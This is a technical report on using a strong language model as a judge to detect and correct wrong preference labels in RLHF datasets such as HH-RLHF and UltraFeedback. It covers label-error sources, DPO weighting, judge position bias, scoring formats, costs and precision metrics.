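# Using a strong language model to find and correct wrong preference labels

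## Preference labels and the ways they go wrong

Chat models learn much of their behaviour from comparisons. A developer collects prompts, obtains two responses to each, and has a person or another language model label the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together form a preference pair. The response labelled better is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. A dataset may hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and some of the labels are wrong. In this report, a label is wrong if careful annotators applying the dataset's own criteria would reverse it.

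One way to look for wrong preference labels is to have a strong language model, the judge, score both responses in each pair. If the rejected response scores higher, the label is suspect. Yeh and Li (2025) tested this procedure in *Clean First, Align Later*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, as part of a comparison of 13 cleaning methods. Data cleaners can then delete a suspect pair, swap its two responses or leave it alone, and the right choice depends on why the label looked wrong.

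### Who does the labelling

Many labellers are contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40, hired through Upwork and Scale AI using a screening test. These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. So even screened and paid labellers disagree on roughly a quarter of comparisons.

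Anthropic took a looser approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and on Upwork and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They vetted workers on their writing but not on the quality of their labels. They later checked about 320 comparisons and found that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, though they suspected that this sample was worse than the dataset as a whole. They also did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

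Language models can also label preferences, as GPT-4 did for the dataset presented in *UltraFeedback* (2023). To check its labels, the paper had three people compare 400 pairs from that dataset and three others. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. These figures are lower than InstructGPT's, but they count ties as a third option, so chance agreement is 33%. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with one another.

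A preference label can be disputed without being wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and notes that two reasonable annotators may differ. It also notes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Rewarding a confident wrong answer is an error worth finding, but a disagreement between reasonable annotators may not involve an error.

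### Four datasets that recur

Most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, point out, so research on label errors leans on a few open datasets. Four of them come up again and again:

- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset from the work of Bai and colleagues, with about 169,000 pairs from crowdworkers' conversations with models, one part labelled for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness.
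- UltraFeedback contains responses from 17 models, which GPT-4 scored for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness; a version cut down to two responses per prompt has about 61,000 pairs.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built around 19 categories of harm, has 166,800 preference labels from people working with AI, some separating helpfulness from harmlessness and some giving one overall preference.
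- HelpSteer2 is small, at about 9,100 pairs, but three to five people rated each response on five qualities, and crowdworkers then compared the two responses on a seven-option scale.

HH-RLHF has a quirk that anyone re-judging it should know about. In the harmlessness part, workers were trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour, and Bai and colleagues told them to pick the *more* harmful response. A developer who wants a harmless model has to turn that choice round, so that the response the worker passed over counts as the better one. (Yeh and Li describe the instruction the other way, as a request for the less harmful response; the original paper is clear.)

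### How a wrong label misleads training

The usual mathematics of preference pairs comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between the rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

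With equal rewards the chance is 50%. With a lead of 2 it is about 88%.

Developers use this formula in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the dataset, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Developers then use reinforcement learning to steer the chat model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

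Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of that reinforcement-learning step: earn high reward without drifting too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the chat model as it stood before preference training. For any given reward there is a best model $\pi$ for this goal, and the relation between the two runs backwards as well. Given the model, the reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises drift. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the chat model $\pi_\theta$ itself:

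$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the current model's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected responses.

Each training step on a pair makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, so the step is larger when the model's current ranking contradicts the label.

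That weighting is sensible when labels are right, but it makes reversed labels harmful. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair from HH-RLHF in which a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rejected response suggests a large dog bed, a throw pillow and toys. The chosen response advises the user to talk to the dog and let it explain what it needs. At the start of DPO training, the model equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5 whichever response is labeled as chosen. A training step on this pair therefore makes the useless answer more likely and the useful one less likely.

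Suppose that other pairs have taught the model to favour concrete suggestions, and that the response suggesting the bed and toys leads by 2 in implicit reward, a number chosen for illustration. A correct label would give the pair a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12, because the model has little left to learn from it. The reversed label gives it a weight of $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88, which is more than seven times as large. A wrong label therefore gets more weight the more strongly the model already favours the better response. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model, because its loss has the same form.

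Bradley-Terry allows for some stray labels, since a lead of 2 still implies that 12% of labels will go the other way. But it treats them as near-ties in people's preferences, which poorly describes a labeller who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, add a second stage for such mistakes. If $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of a label and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that something flips it afterwards, the probability of seeing that label in the data becomes $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. With $p$ at 88% and $\varepsilon$ at 10%, this is about 80%. They let $\varepsilon$ differ from pair to pair and estimate it from features such as the length of the responses and how hard they are to read, which seems more realistic than one flat error rate. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024)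 in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could lower the win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model's responses win, by 30%.

### Six reasons a label can look wrong

Unlike the dog-present label, many suspect labels are not plain mistakes. The best evidence on what else they might be comes from the same study by Yeh and colleagues, who ran eight publicly available reward models over HH-RLHF and counted, for each pair, how many gave the chosen response the higher score. All eight did so for 37.07% of pairs, four to seven for 37.16%, one to three for 18.66%, and none for 7.11%.

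They then drew 40 pairs from each of these four groups, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part, and had three new annotators label all 160 pairs, giving 480 annotations. The annotators were as free as the original workers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless", but they had the added option of answering that both responses were good or both were bad. They also wrote down their reasons. Yeh and colleagues sorted the troublesome cases by cause and identified six sources of unreliability. The table gives the share of each source within three kinds of trouble.

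| Source of unreliability | No reward model supports the label, and most new annotators oppose it | Most new annotators say "both are bad" | New annotators disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
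| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The dog-present pair is an example of mislabelling. In another, a user who likes the idea of board games for a date asks for other recommendations, and the chosen response keeps discussing board games while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking. Other pairs involve highly subjective requests. When someone asks what else to do in San Diego, one response suggests Legoland and the zoo, the other suggests shopping and craft beer, and the better answer depends on the tourist. Annotators can also have different criteria. If one response to a laundry question asks for more detail and the other gives advice immediately, some annotators will prefer to be asked and others will want an answer.

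A subtler kind of disagreement can arise when annotators use the same criterion but apply different thresholds. In one example, the question was when Black Friday sales start. One response was that it depends on the business, and the other was that they generally do not start until November. The annotators all judged helpfulness, but some marked both responses as good and others marked both as bad.

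In the last two sources, neither response deserves to be preferred. For example, a user planning to rob a neighbour's house asks whether to go late at night, and both responses help with the planning. Or a user asks what is wrong with Netflix, and both responses make up faults. A judge scoring the two burglary answers will usually rank one above the other, but the order means very little. Yeh and Li read a sample of pairs on which GPT-4o and a committee of reward models disagreed, and estimated that when both responses are harmful, the judge agrees with the label about half the time. About half of these pairs would then look mislabelled, but swapping the two responses would correct nothing, so Yeh and colleagues treat each group of sources differently.

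In the first column, where no reward model supports the label and the new annotators also oppose it, 64% of cases are due to mislabelling. This does not mean that 64% of all mislabelled pairs are in that group, although Yeh and colleagues word it that way at one point. They sampled only 40 pairs from the group, and the column's percentages fit a count of 21 mislabelled pairs out of 33. The zero in the "both are bad" column is perhaps the more useful figure because it holds almost by definition. If neither response is acceptable, reversing the label cannot make it right.

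In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that some annotations reflect no preference at all. People may answer only because they are required to, or make up an opinion on the spot that would be different the next day. Other annotators are consistent but judge a different quality from their colleagues, for example taking "helpful" to mean informative rather than emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They worry about value-laden questions, where the result depends a good deal on which annotators are counted. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators in a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a judge contradicts a label that reflects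 no real preference, it has not found an error in the sense used here, though it may have found a pair that is not worth training on. Lasting disagreement between groups of annotators is a separate problem that relabelling cannot settle.

### How many labels are wrong

Published estimates of the error rate vary widely, even for the same dataset, and much of the variation comes from how errors are detected. Yeh and colleagues report low or no agreement on over 25% of HH-RLHF, meaning that at most three of eight reward models supported the label. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns low probability. Djuhera and colleagues used a single reward model.

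| Dataset | Detector | Share suspect |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Eight reward models, at most three supporting the label (Yeh and colleagues) | 25.8% |
| HH-RLHF | The same eight, none supporting the label (Yeh and colleagues) | 7.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 6.1% |
| UltraFeedback | One reward model (Djuhera and colleagues) | 20–30% |
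| PKU-SafeRLHF | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 1.4% |

None of these figures is a measured error rate. The committee figure counts disagreement with reward models, which Yeh and colleagues acknowledge may not match people's preferences. The models also had no option to mark both responses as bad. This matters most in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the low and no-agreement groups make up 39% of pairs, against 21% in the helpfulness part, and where the new annotators often chose "both are bad". The committee may also miss some errors. Yeh and colleagues chose outside reward models because these should be less prone to repeating the dataset's mistakes, but the developers of at least five of the eight had trained them on HH-RLHF. Those models may have learned some of its errors and would then agree with wrong labels.

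As a rough check on the committee figure, if the new annotators had opposed every label in the 7.1% of pairs whose label no reward model supported, and 64% of those were plain mislabelling, the mislabelled pairs would make up under 5% of HH-RLHF. There are surely more among the pairs on which the reward models split, but nobody has counted them, and the 64% comes from a small sample. Still, the gap between 5% and 25% suggests how much of a headline noise figure could consist of taste, thresholds and pairs with no good response.

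The Cleanlab figures have a different weakness. They probably describe individual responses rather than pairs. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, and their method classes each response separately as good or bad. But "chosen" in HH-RLHF only meant better than the other response in the pair. A poor response that beat a worse one is therefore correctly labelled within the pair, but can look mislabelled on its own. The results fit this explanation. The estimates are highest for HH-RLHF and SHP, a collection of human preferences (47.8%), and in both datasets the labels record which of two responses won. The estimates are low for datasets with ratings of individual responses, such as UltraFeedback and the original HelpSteer (3.6%). In the same paper's experiments, Pan and colleagues split such ratings at the median, and for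 PKU-SafeRLHF they use the severity of harm. If the 1.4% estimate is based on the same labels, it reflects how consistently annotators graded severity and has little to do with which response they preferred.

UltraFeedback shows most directly how much the estimated share of wrong labels depends on the detection method. Cleanlab flags 6% of its items, while the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used does not support the label in 20–30% of pairs, making those labels suspect. They suggest that some of the preferences are arbitrary or rest on nearly identical responses, and these would again be pairs without a better response. Neither figure would justify claiming that a particular share of UltraFeedback's labels is wrong.

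Yeh and Li say that there is no ground truth for the correctness of preference data, and that their benchmark therefore cannot measure how many bad labels a cleaning method catches or how many good ones it flags by mistake. To measure this for a particular dataset, careful annotators can relabel a random sample by the dataset's own criteria, with an option for pairs in which neither response is better.

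## Prompting a judge to score the two responses

Yeh and Li published the full prompt they gave GPT-4o, so readers can follow one judgement from start to finish and see where a data cleaner might do things differently.

### One call, from prompt to flag

The call has two parts. The first is a system message, which holds standing instructions and comes before the rest of the input. Yeh and Li use it to ask GPT-4o to rate the harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail of two assistants' answers. They also ask it to consider relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Each answer gets one overall score from 1 to 10. They tell GPT-4o to print the two scores on a line of their own and then explain them at length, and not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement.

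The second part is the user message. It contains the prompt from the dataset and the two responses, headed "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2". A random draw decides which response goes first. (The system message refers to a question "displayed above", although the question comes after it. A new prompt need not copy this slip.)

A script then reads the scores from the first line of the reply and matches them to the responses. It flags the pair if the rejected response scored higher by any amount, and keeps the label if the scores tie. A data cleaner can instead require a larger lead, as the next section explains.

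Yeh and Li illustrate the prompt with a user who asks about the symptoms of caffeine withdrawal. Assistant 1 replies that the body produces more adrenaline, which causes anything from jitteriness and restlessness to lethargy and drowsiness. Assistant 2 lists mental tiredness, poor concentration, trouble sleeping, headaches, jitteriness, muscle pain and vomiting. The second answer is more useful because the first omits headache, one of the best-known symptoms, and spends much of its length on a doubtful explanation.

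Suppose GPT-4o gives Assistant 1's answer a 5 and Assistant 2's an 8 (these numbers are invented). Yeh and Li do not say which answer the dataset prefers. If the dataset prefers Assistant 2's answer, the scores agree with the label and the script does not flag the pair. The script does flag it if the dataset prefers Assistant 1's, because the rejected answer then scores 3 points higher.

The prompt doesn't tell GPT-4o which response the annotator chose, and that is worth keeping in any version. A judge that sees the label may defer to it, and its agreement would then not be evidence that the label is correct. Leaving out the word "chosen" is not quite enough, because the order of the responses can also reveal the label or bias the check. If the chosen response always came first, a judge that favours the first response would approve wrong labels, and one that favours the second would flag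 correct ones. RewardBench, a test set of about 3,000 pairs with a known better response, always stores the better one first, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, shuffled the order before testing judges on it.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of what they say. Norman and colleagues measured it in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of about 2,400 expert-judged comparisons of chatbot answers. They recorded how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 19.2 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B. It was 4.5 for GPT-4o and 8.3 for OpenAI's later GPT-5.4, so newer judges are not always less biased.

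An average like this can hide much of a judge's position bias, because a lean towards the first response on some pairs cancels out a lean towards the second on others. The flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the responses swap places, captures both. Norman and colleagues measured it for 16 judges and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

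Other tests have found much higher rates. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) ran three open-weight judges on the MultiPref preference dataset, and they reversed their verdicts on 45%, 25% and 24% of pairs. Lech Mazur (2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model flipped on 45% of the pairs where it gave decisive verdicts, and GPT-5.4 flipped on 66%. Near-identical stories are an extreme case, but preference datasets also contain many close pairs.

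A judge's lean towards the first or second response is hard to correct for in advance because it can vary between tests of the same model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared news summaries and picked whichever came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. The same model was nearly balanced on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, by 273 to 27, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. With so few questions, some of that could reflect which answers were better.

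Yeh and Li's random order keeps position bias from systematically favouring chosen or rejected responses, but it doesn't remove the bias from the verdict on an individual pair. If that verdict depends entirely on the order, a single call in random order will flag the pair half the time, whether or not its label is right. At the two median flip rates above, up to 4.5% or 8.5% of a dataset would be flagged by chance. For the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, that is roughly 7,000 to 14,000 flags, about as many as the previous section's rough estimate of plainly mislabelled pairs.

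### Judging both orders

Judging each pair a second time with the responses swapped shows whether the scores depend on position. Suppose the label favours Assistant 1's caffeine answer, and the judge scores it 5 against 8 in the first order and 6 against 7 in the second. The rejected answer scores higher both times, so the pair stays flagged. If instead the response shown first gets 6 and the one shown second gets 7 in both calls, each answer scores higher once. These scores follow position, so they give no reason to doubt the label.

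In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open-weight judges on JudgeBench. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap matched the correct answer 60–69% of the time, compared with 47–51% for verdicts that flipped, so flagging a label based on a flipped verdict is close to guessing. Shaik and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict flips from the judge's internal activations during the first call. Given one pair that flips and one that does not, the classifier correctly identified which was more likely to flip 62–85% of the time, depending on the judge. This might save some second calls, but it won't work with closed models because it requires access to the model's internals.

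Averaging over the two response orders usually helps. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks and found that averaging raised mean agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%. Agreement rose from 55.1% to 58.2% on HH-RLHF and from 56.4% to 60.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF. These are not quite accuracy figures, since some of the human labels are wrong. The exception was a benchmark built so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. Averaging lowered agreement there from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had been partly masking a bias towards length.

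Data cleaners also need a rule for pairs on which the two orders disagree. The usual one, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to record a tie, which in cleaning means no flag. The alternative is to combine the strength of the two preferences before deciding. With scores, this means computing the rejected response's average lead:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(s_r^{(1)} - s_c^{(1)}\big) + \big(s_r^{(2)} - s_c^{(2)}\big)\Big]$$

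Here $s_r$ and $s_c$ are the scores of the rejected and chosen responses, and the superscripts mark the two orders. The script flags the pair if $d$ is above zero, or above a stricter threshold. For the caffeine pair, the leads of 3 and 1 average to 2.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that a judge's verdicts still carry information when they differ between the two orders. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B chose between "better", "equal" and "worse", combining the two orders' probabilities before picking a verdict gave 73.1% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 56.7% for picking a verdict in each order and then combining the verdicts. Much of the difference comes from how the second method handles ties, which earned half a point. For cleaning, the tie rule is the cautious choice when a flag will change the data, and the average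 lead is better for ranking pairs by how suspect their labels are.

Yeh and Li used both orders when they compared the trained models' responses, but not when they cleaned the data. There they relied on telling the judge to ignore order, which is a weak safeguard. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes a similar instruction that backfired. After it was added to a setup that had been more balanced, the judge chose option A only 26.6% of the time.

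### Scores or a direct comparison

A judge can score each response in a separate call, score both in one call (as Yeh and Li do), or name the better one without scoring. Separate calls avoid position bias, since each response is alone in the prompt. Comparing the responses side by side lets the judge detect differences that it would miss in separate calls.

Wang and colleagues tested all three formats, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. For the two formats that show both responses, they tested the responses in both orders. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

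| Judge and format | Explanation first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, both scores in one call | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o, direct comparison | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both scores in one call | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct comparison | 74.2% | 68.6% |

GPT-4o did best with direct comparison and the small Llama model did best with separate scores, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues recommend for large and small judges. GPT-4o's results differed only modestly between formats, and on MT-Bench its verdict-only result was slightly better with two scores in one call (86.8%) than with direct comparison (85.9%). Unlike a bare verdict, scores also give a data cleaner the size of the lead and how good each response was.

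The table uses the mean of the judge's score distribution rather than the score it would print. Before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Normally the most likely score is printed and the rest of the distribution is lost. The mean keeps it:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k \, P(\text{score} = k)$$

Suppose one response has a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of a 6, while the other has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8. Both would get a printed score of 7, but their mean scores are 6.7 and 7.4, so the second response ranks higher.

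Such ties are common. When GPT-4o scored responses separately on a 9-point scale, Wang and colleagues found that the most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. A 99-point scale did not reduce ties, which occurred on 20% of pairs. On the pairs that tied on the 9-point scale, the mean had an accuracy of 72%. Overall, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy with separate scores from 84.0% to 88.0%, and across all their models and formats it beat the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. Calculating the mean directly requires the judge's provider to reveal the probabilities, and Norman and colleagues report that most providers in their study did not. A data cleaner without them can approximate the mean by sampling several scores at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, but this takes more calls.

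### Ties and pairs with no good response

Wang and colleagues got the best results from direct comparison when they gave the judge only two options. When Llama-3.1-8B explained before judging, it scored 74.2% on RewardBench with two options, 73.2% with "equal" added, and 70.0% with five grades of preference. But every pair in RewardBench has a better response, so declaring a tie can only lower a judge's score. Preference datasets also contain pairs like the two burglary answers, and forcing a choice on those produces meaningless flags.

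Yeh and Li's prompt allows equal scores but has no "both are bad" option. Storing the scores preserves some of that information. When a label is flagged, scores of 8 and 5 suggest that it may be wrong, while scores of 2 and 1 suggest that both responses are poor. Adding a separate field for whether either response is acceptable would be safer than inferring this from the scores. It would also make the judge's answers comparable with those of human annotators who had a "both are bad" option, like the ones Yeh and colleagues recruited.

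### Reasoning first, and asking more than once

Language models write from left to right, so reasoning can improve the scores only if it comes before them. In Yeh and Li's prompt the explanation comes after the scores, so it can only serve as a record for someone checking the flags later, and even then it may be a justification made up after the fact.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, asking the judge to explain its reasoning first often made its judgments worse. When they used the mean of the judge's score distribution, the two scoring formats did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. After the judge wrote out one line of argument, its probabilities clustered around a single score and the finer differences disappeared. Explaining first also made severe position bias more common, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it as a remedy for that bias. The main exception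 was direct comparison by small models, as Llama's last row in the table shows.

Those tests used short explanations by models from 2024. Current models produce long reasoning of their own, and some don't let users turn it off. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's interface rejects requests to run that model without reasoning. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning wherever a judge had it, so their figures do not show whether it helps. Mazur's result suggests that reasoning does not eliminate position bias, since GPT-5.4 was running at a high reasoning setting when it flipped on 66% of story pairs. Anyone cleaning a dataset should compare both settings on a relabelled sample before paying for reasoning on the whole dataset.

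Repeating the same call is usually a poor use of money. With randomness turned off, Shaik and colleagues got identical verdicts when they repeated 100 pairs in the same order, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47 of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Hosted models are less consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts from two hosted judges varied between identical runs even at temperature 0. But repeats only average out this kind of randomness, and a consistent judge can still be badly biased. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias in Norman and colleagues' study but scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across repeated runs. If the budget allows two calls per pair, the second should use the other order. Further calls might go to a different judge, which the next section covers.

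Small changes in output format can affect a judge's verdicts more than rerunning the same prompt does. Jha kept the prompt, temperature and random seed fixed and changed only how the judge had to write its answer, from a structured record to a bare symbol. The judge gave the same verdict in both formats on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. In 146 pairs the verdict switched from the first response to the second, and in 3 it switched the other way. The documentation of any cleaning run should therefore include the exact output format, and a judge's measured accuracy applies only to the format in which it was tested.

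### Matching the dataset's criteria

Yeh and Li's prompt combines helpfulness, harmlessness and level of detail into one score, without instructions for weighing them. The HH-RLHF annotators compared responses only on helpfulness in one half of the dataset and only on harm in the other. Yeh and Li combined the two halves and cleaned both with the same prompt.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked flat. One response refuses in a sentence, and the other gives detailed instructions for picking the lock. In the harmlessness half, the refusal is the right choice, but a judge weighing everything together might give the refusal 5 and the instructions 6, and so flag a correct label. In the helpfulness half, the judge can make the opposite error by marking down the more useful answer for being slightly risky. The caffeine pair is a milder case, because Assistant 2's answer is more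 helpful but neither answer does any harm. A judge asked only about harmlessness should call it a tie.

In all of these cases, the judge may be following its instructions perfectly, but it has answered a different question from the annotator, so its disagreement is weak evidence that the label is wrong. Yeh and Li do not report separate results for the two halves, so it is unclear how many of their flags arose this way.

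The mismatch between the judge's criteria and those behind the labels varies by dataset. Creativity is not among UltraFeedback's four criteria, so a judge that rewards it will disagree with some labels that aren't wrong. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Yeh and Li used the overall-preference labels, which suit a combined score better.

The fix is to write a separate prompt for each criterion, using the original annotators' instructions where they are available, and to run each prompt only on the pairs that annotators labelled by that criterion. HH-RLHF needs at least two prompts, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Even then, the prompts will only loosely match how the annotators applied the criteria, because they had a lot of freedom to interpret both.

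A judge may also apply the same criteria more like one group of annotators than another. Jha's three judges agreed with the majority of MultiPref's crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the majority of its experts. On a dataset labelled by experts, some of a judge's flags may therefore reflect a crowdworker's view of what makes a good answer.

### What it costs

Yeh and Li put the cost of judging HH-RLHF at about $350. They assumed under 1,000 input tokens and under 20 output tokens per pair (a token is a word or part of a word), at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Using the upper limits:

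$$160{,}800 \times \left(\frac{1{,}000 \times \$2}{1{,}000{,}000} + \frac{20 \times \$8}{1{,}000{,}000}\right) \approx \$322 + \$26 \approx \$347$$

The arithmetic is correct, but 20 tokens are too few for the comprehensive explanation that the prompt requests. Either Yeh and Li cut off the replies or the estimate leaves out the explanations. Replies of 200 tokens would raise the total to about $579. Dropping the explanation would not change the scores, because the judge writes it after them, but it would give reviewers less information.

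The rates are also lower than those for the judge that Yeh and Li name, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* lists that model at $5 and $15, and GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8. The table recomputes the cost for 160,800 pairs with 1,000 input tokens per call. The last column assumes 500 output tokens for reasoning. The price of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, comes from TrustList.

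| Judge (input / output price per million tokens) | One order, 20 output tokens | Both orders, 20 output tokens | Both orders, 500 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 ($2 / $8) | $347 | $695 | $1,930 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 ($5 / $15) | $852 | $1,704 | $4,020 |
| GPT-5.4 ($2.50 / $15) | $450 | $900 | $3,216 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 / $40) | Reasoning required | Reasoning required | $9,005 |

Reasoning adds far more to the cost than judging each pair in the second order does. With GPT-6.2 Astra, every further 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call would add nearly $12,900. With GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 and $1.20, the job in the last column would cost about $257. OpenAI halves all these prices for batch jobs, which return results later, but the results of a cleaning run usually aren't urgent.

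Open-weight judges avoid the fees but take time to run. Jha's three judges each took 49 to 122 minutes to compare 2,500 pairs in both orders on a single workstation. At that speed, judging HH-RLHF would take two to five and a half days.

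## Measuring the judge and setting the threshold for a flag

A judge contradicts some labels because they are wrong and others because it has made a mistake. An audit, in which careful annotators relabel a random sample of pairs, shows how often each happens. The annotators should not see the original labels or the judge's scores.

### Sensitivity, false flags and precision

Two rates describe the judge. Its sensitivity, $s$, is the share of wrong labels that it flags. Its false-flag rate, $f$, is the share of correct labels that it flags. The dataset has a rate of its own, the true error rate $e$, which is the share of its labels that are wrong. Together they determine the flag rate $q$, the share of all pairs that the judge flags:

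$$q = es + (1-e)f$$

The first term is the wrong labels that the judge catches, and the second is the correct labels that it flags by mistake. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is the first term divided by the total:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{es}{q}$$

Suppose 25% of labels are wrong, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 pairs, 250 have wrong labels, and the judge flags 200 of them. It also flags 150 of the 750 correct labels. That makes 350 flags, or 35% of the dataset, and 57% of the flags are right.

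In a cleaner dataset with 10% of labels wrong, the same judge flags 80 of the 100 wrong labels and 180 of the 900 correct ones. The flag rate only drops to 26%, but precision drops to 31%. With 5% of labels wrong, precision would be 17%. Precision drops even though the judge is as good as before, because there are fewer wrong labels to find and more correct ones to flag by mistake.

These formulas assume that every label is either right or wrong. Pairs where neither response is better, like the two burglary answers, are a third group that the audit should count separately. If 100 of the 1,000 pairs in the cleaner dataset are ties like this and the judge flags half of them, that adds 50 flags on pairs that swapping the label can't fix.

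### How accurate current judges are

Benchmarks with known answers give a first estimate of $s$ and $f$. If a judge picks the better response with accuracy $a$, whether the hidden label is right or wrong, it will flag a share $a$ of wrong labels and $1-a$ of correct ones. The table shows how often four of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested in June 2026 agreed with the reference labels.

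| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.3% | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.2% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |

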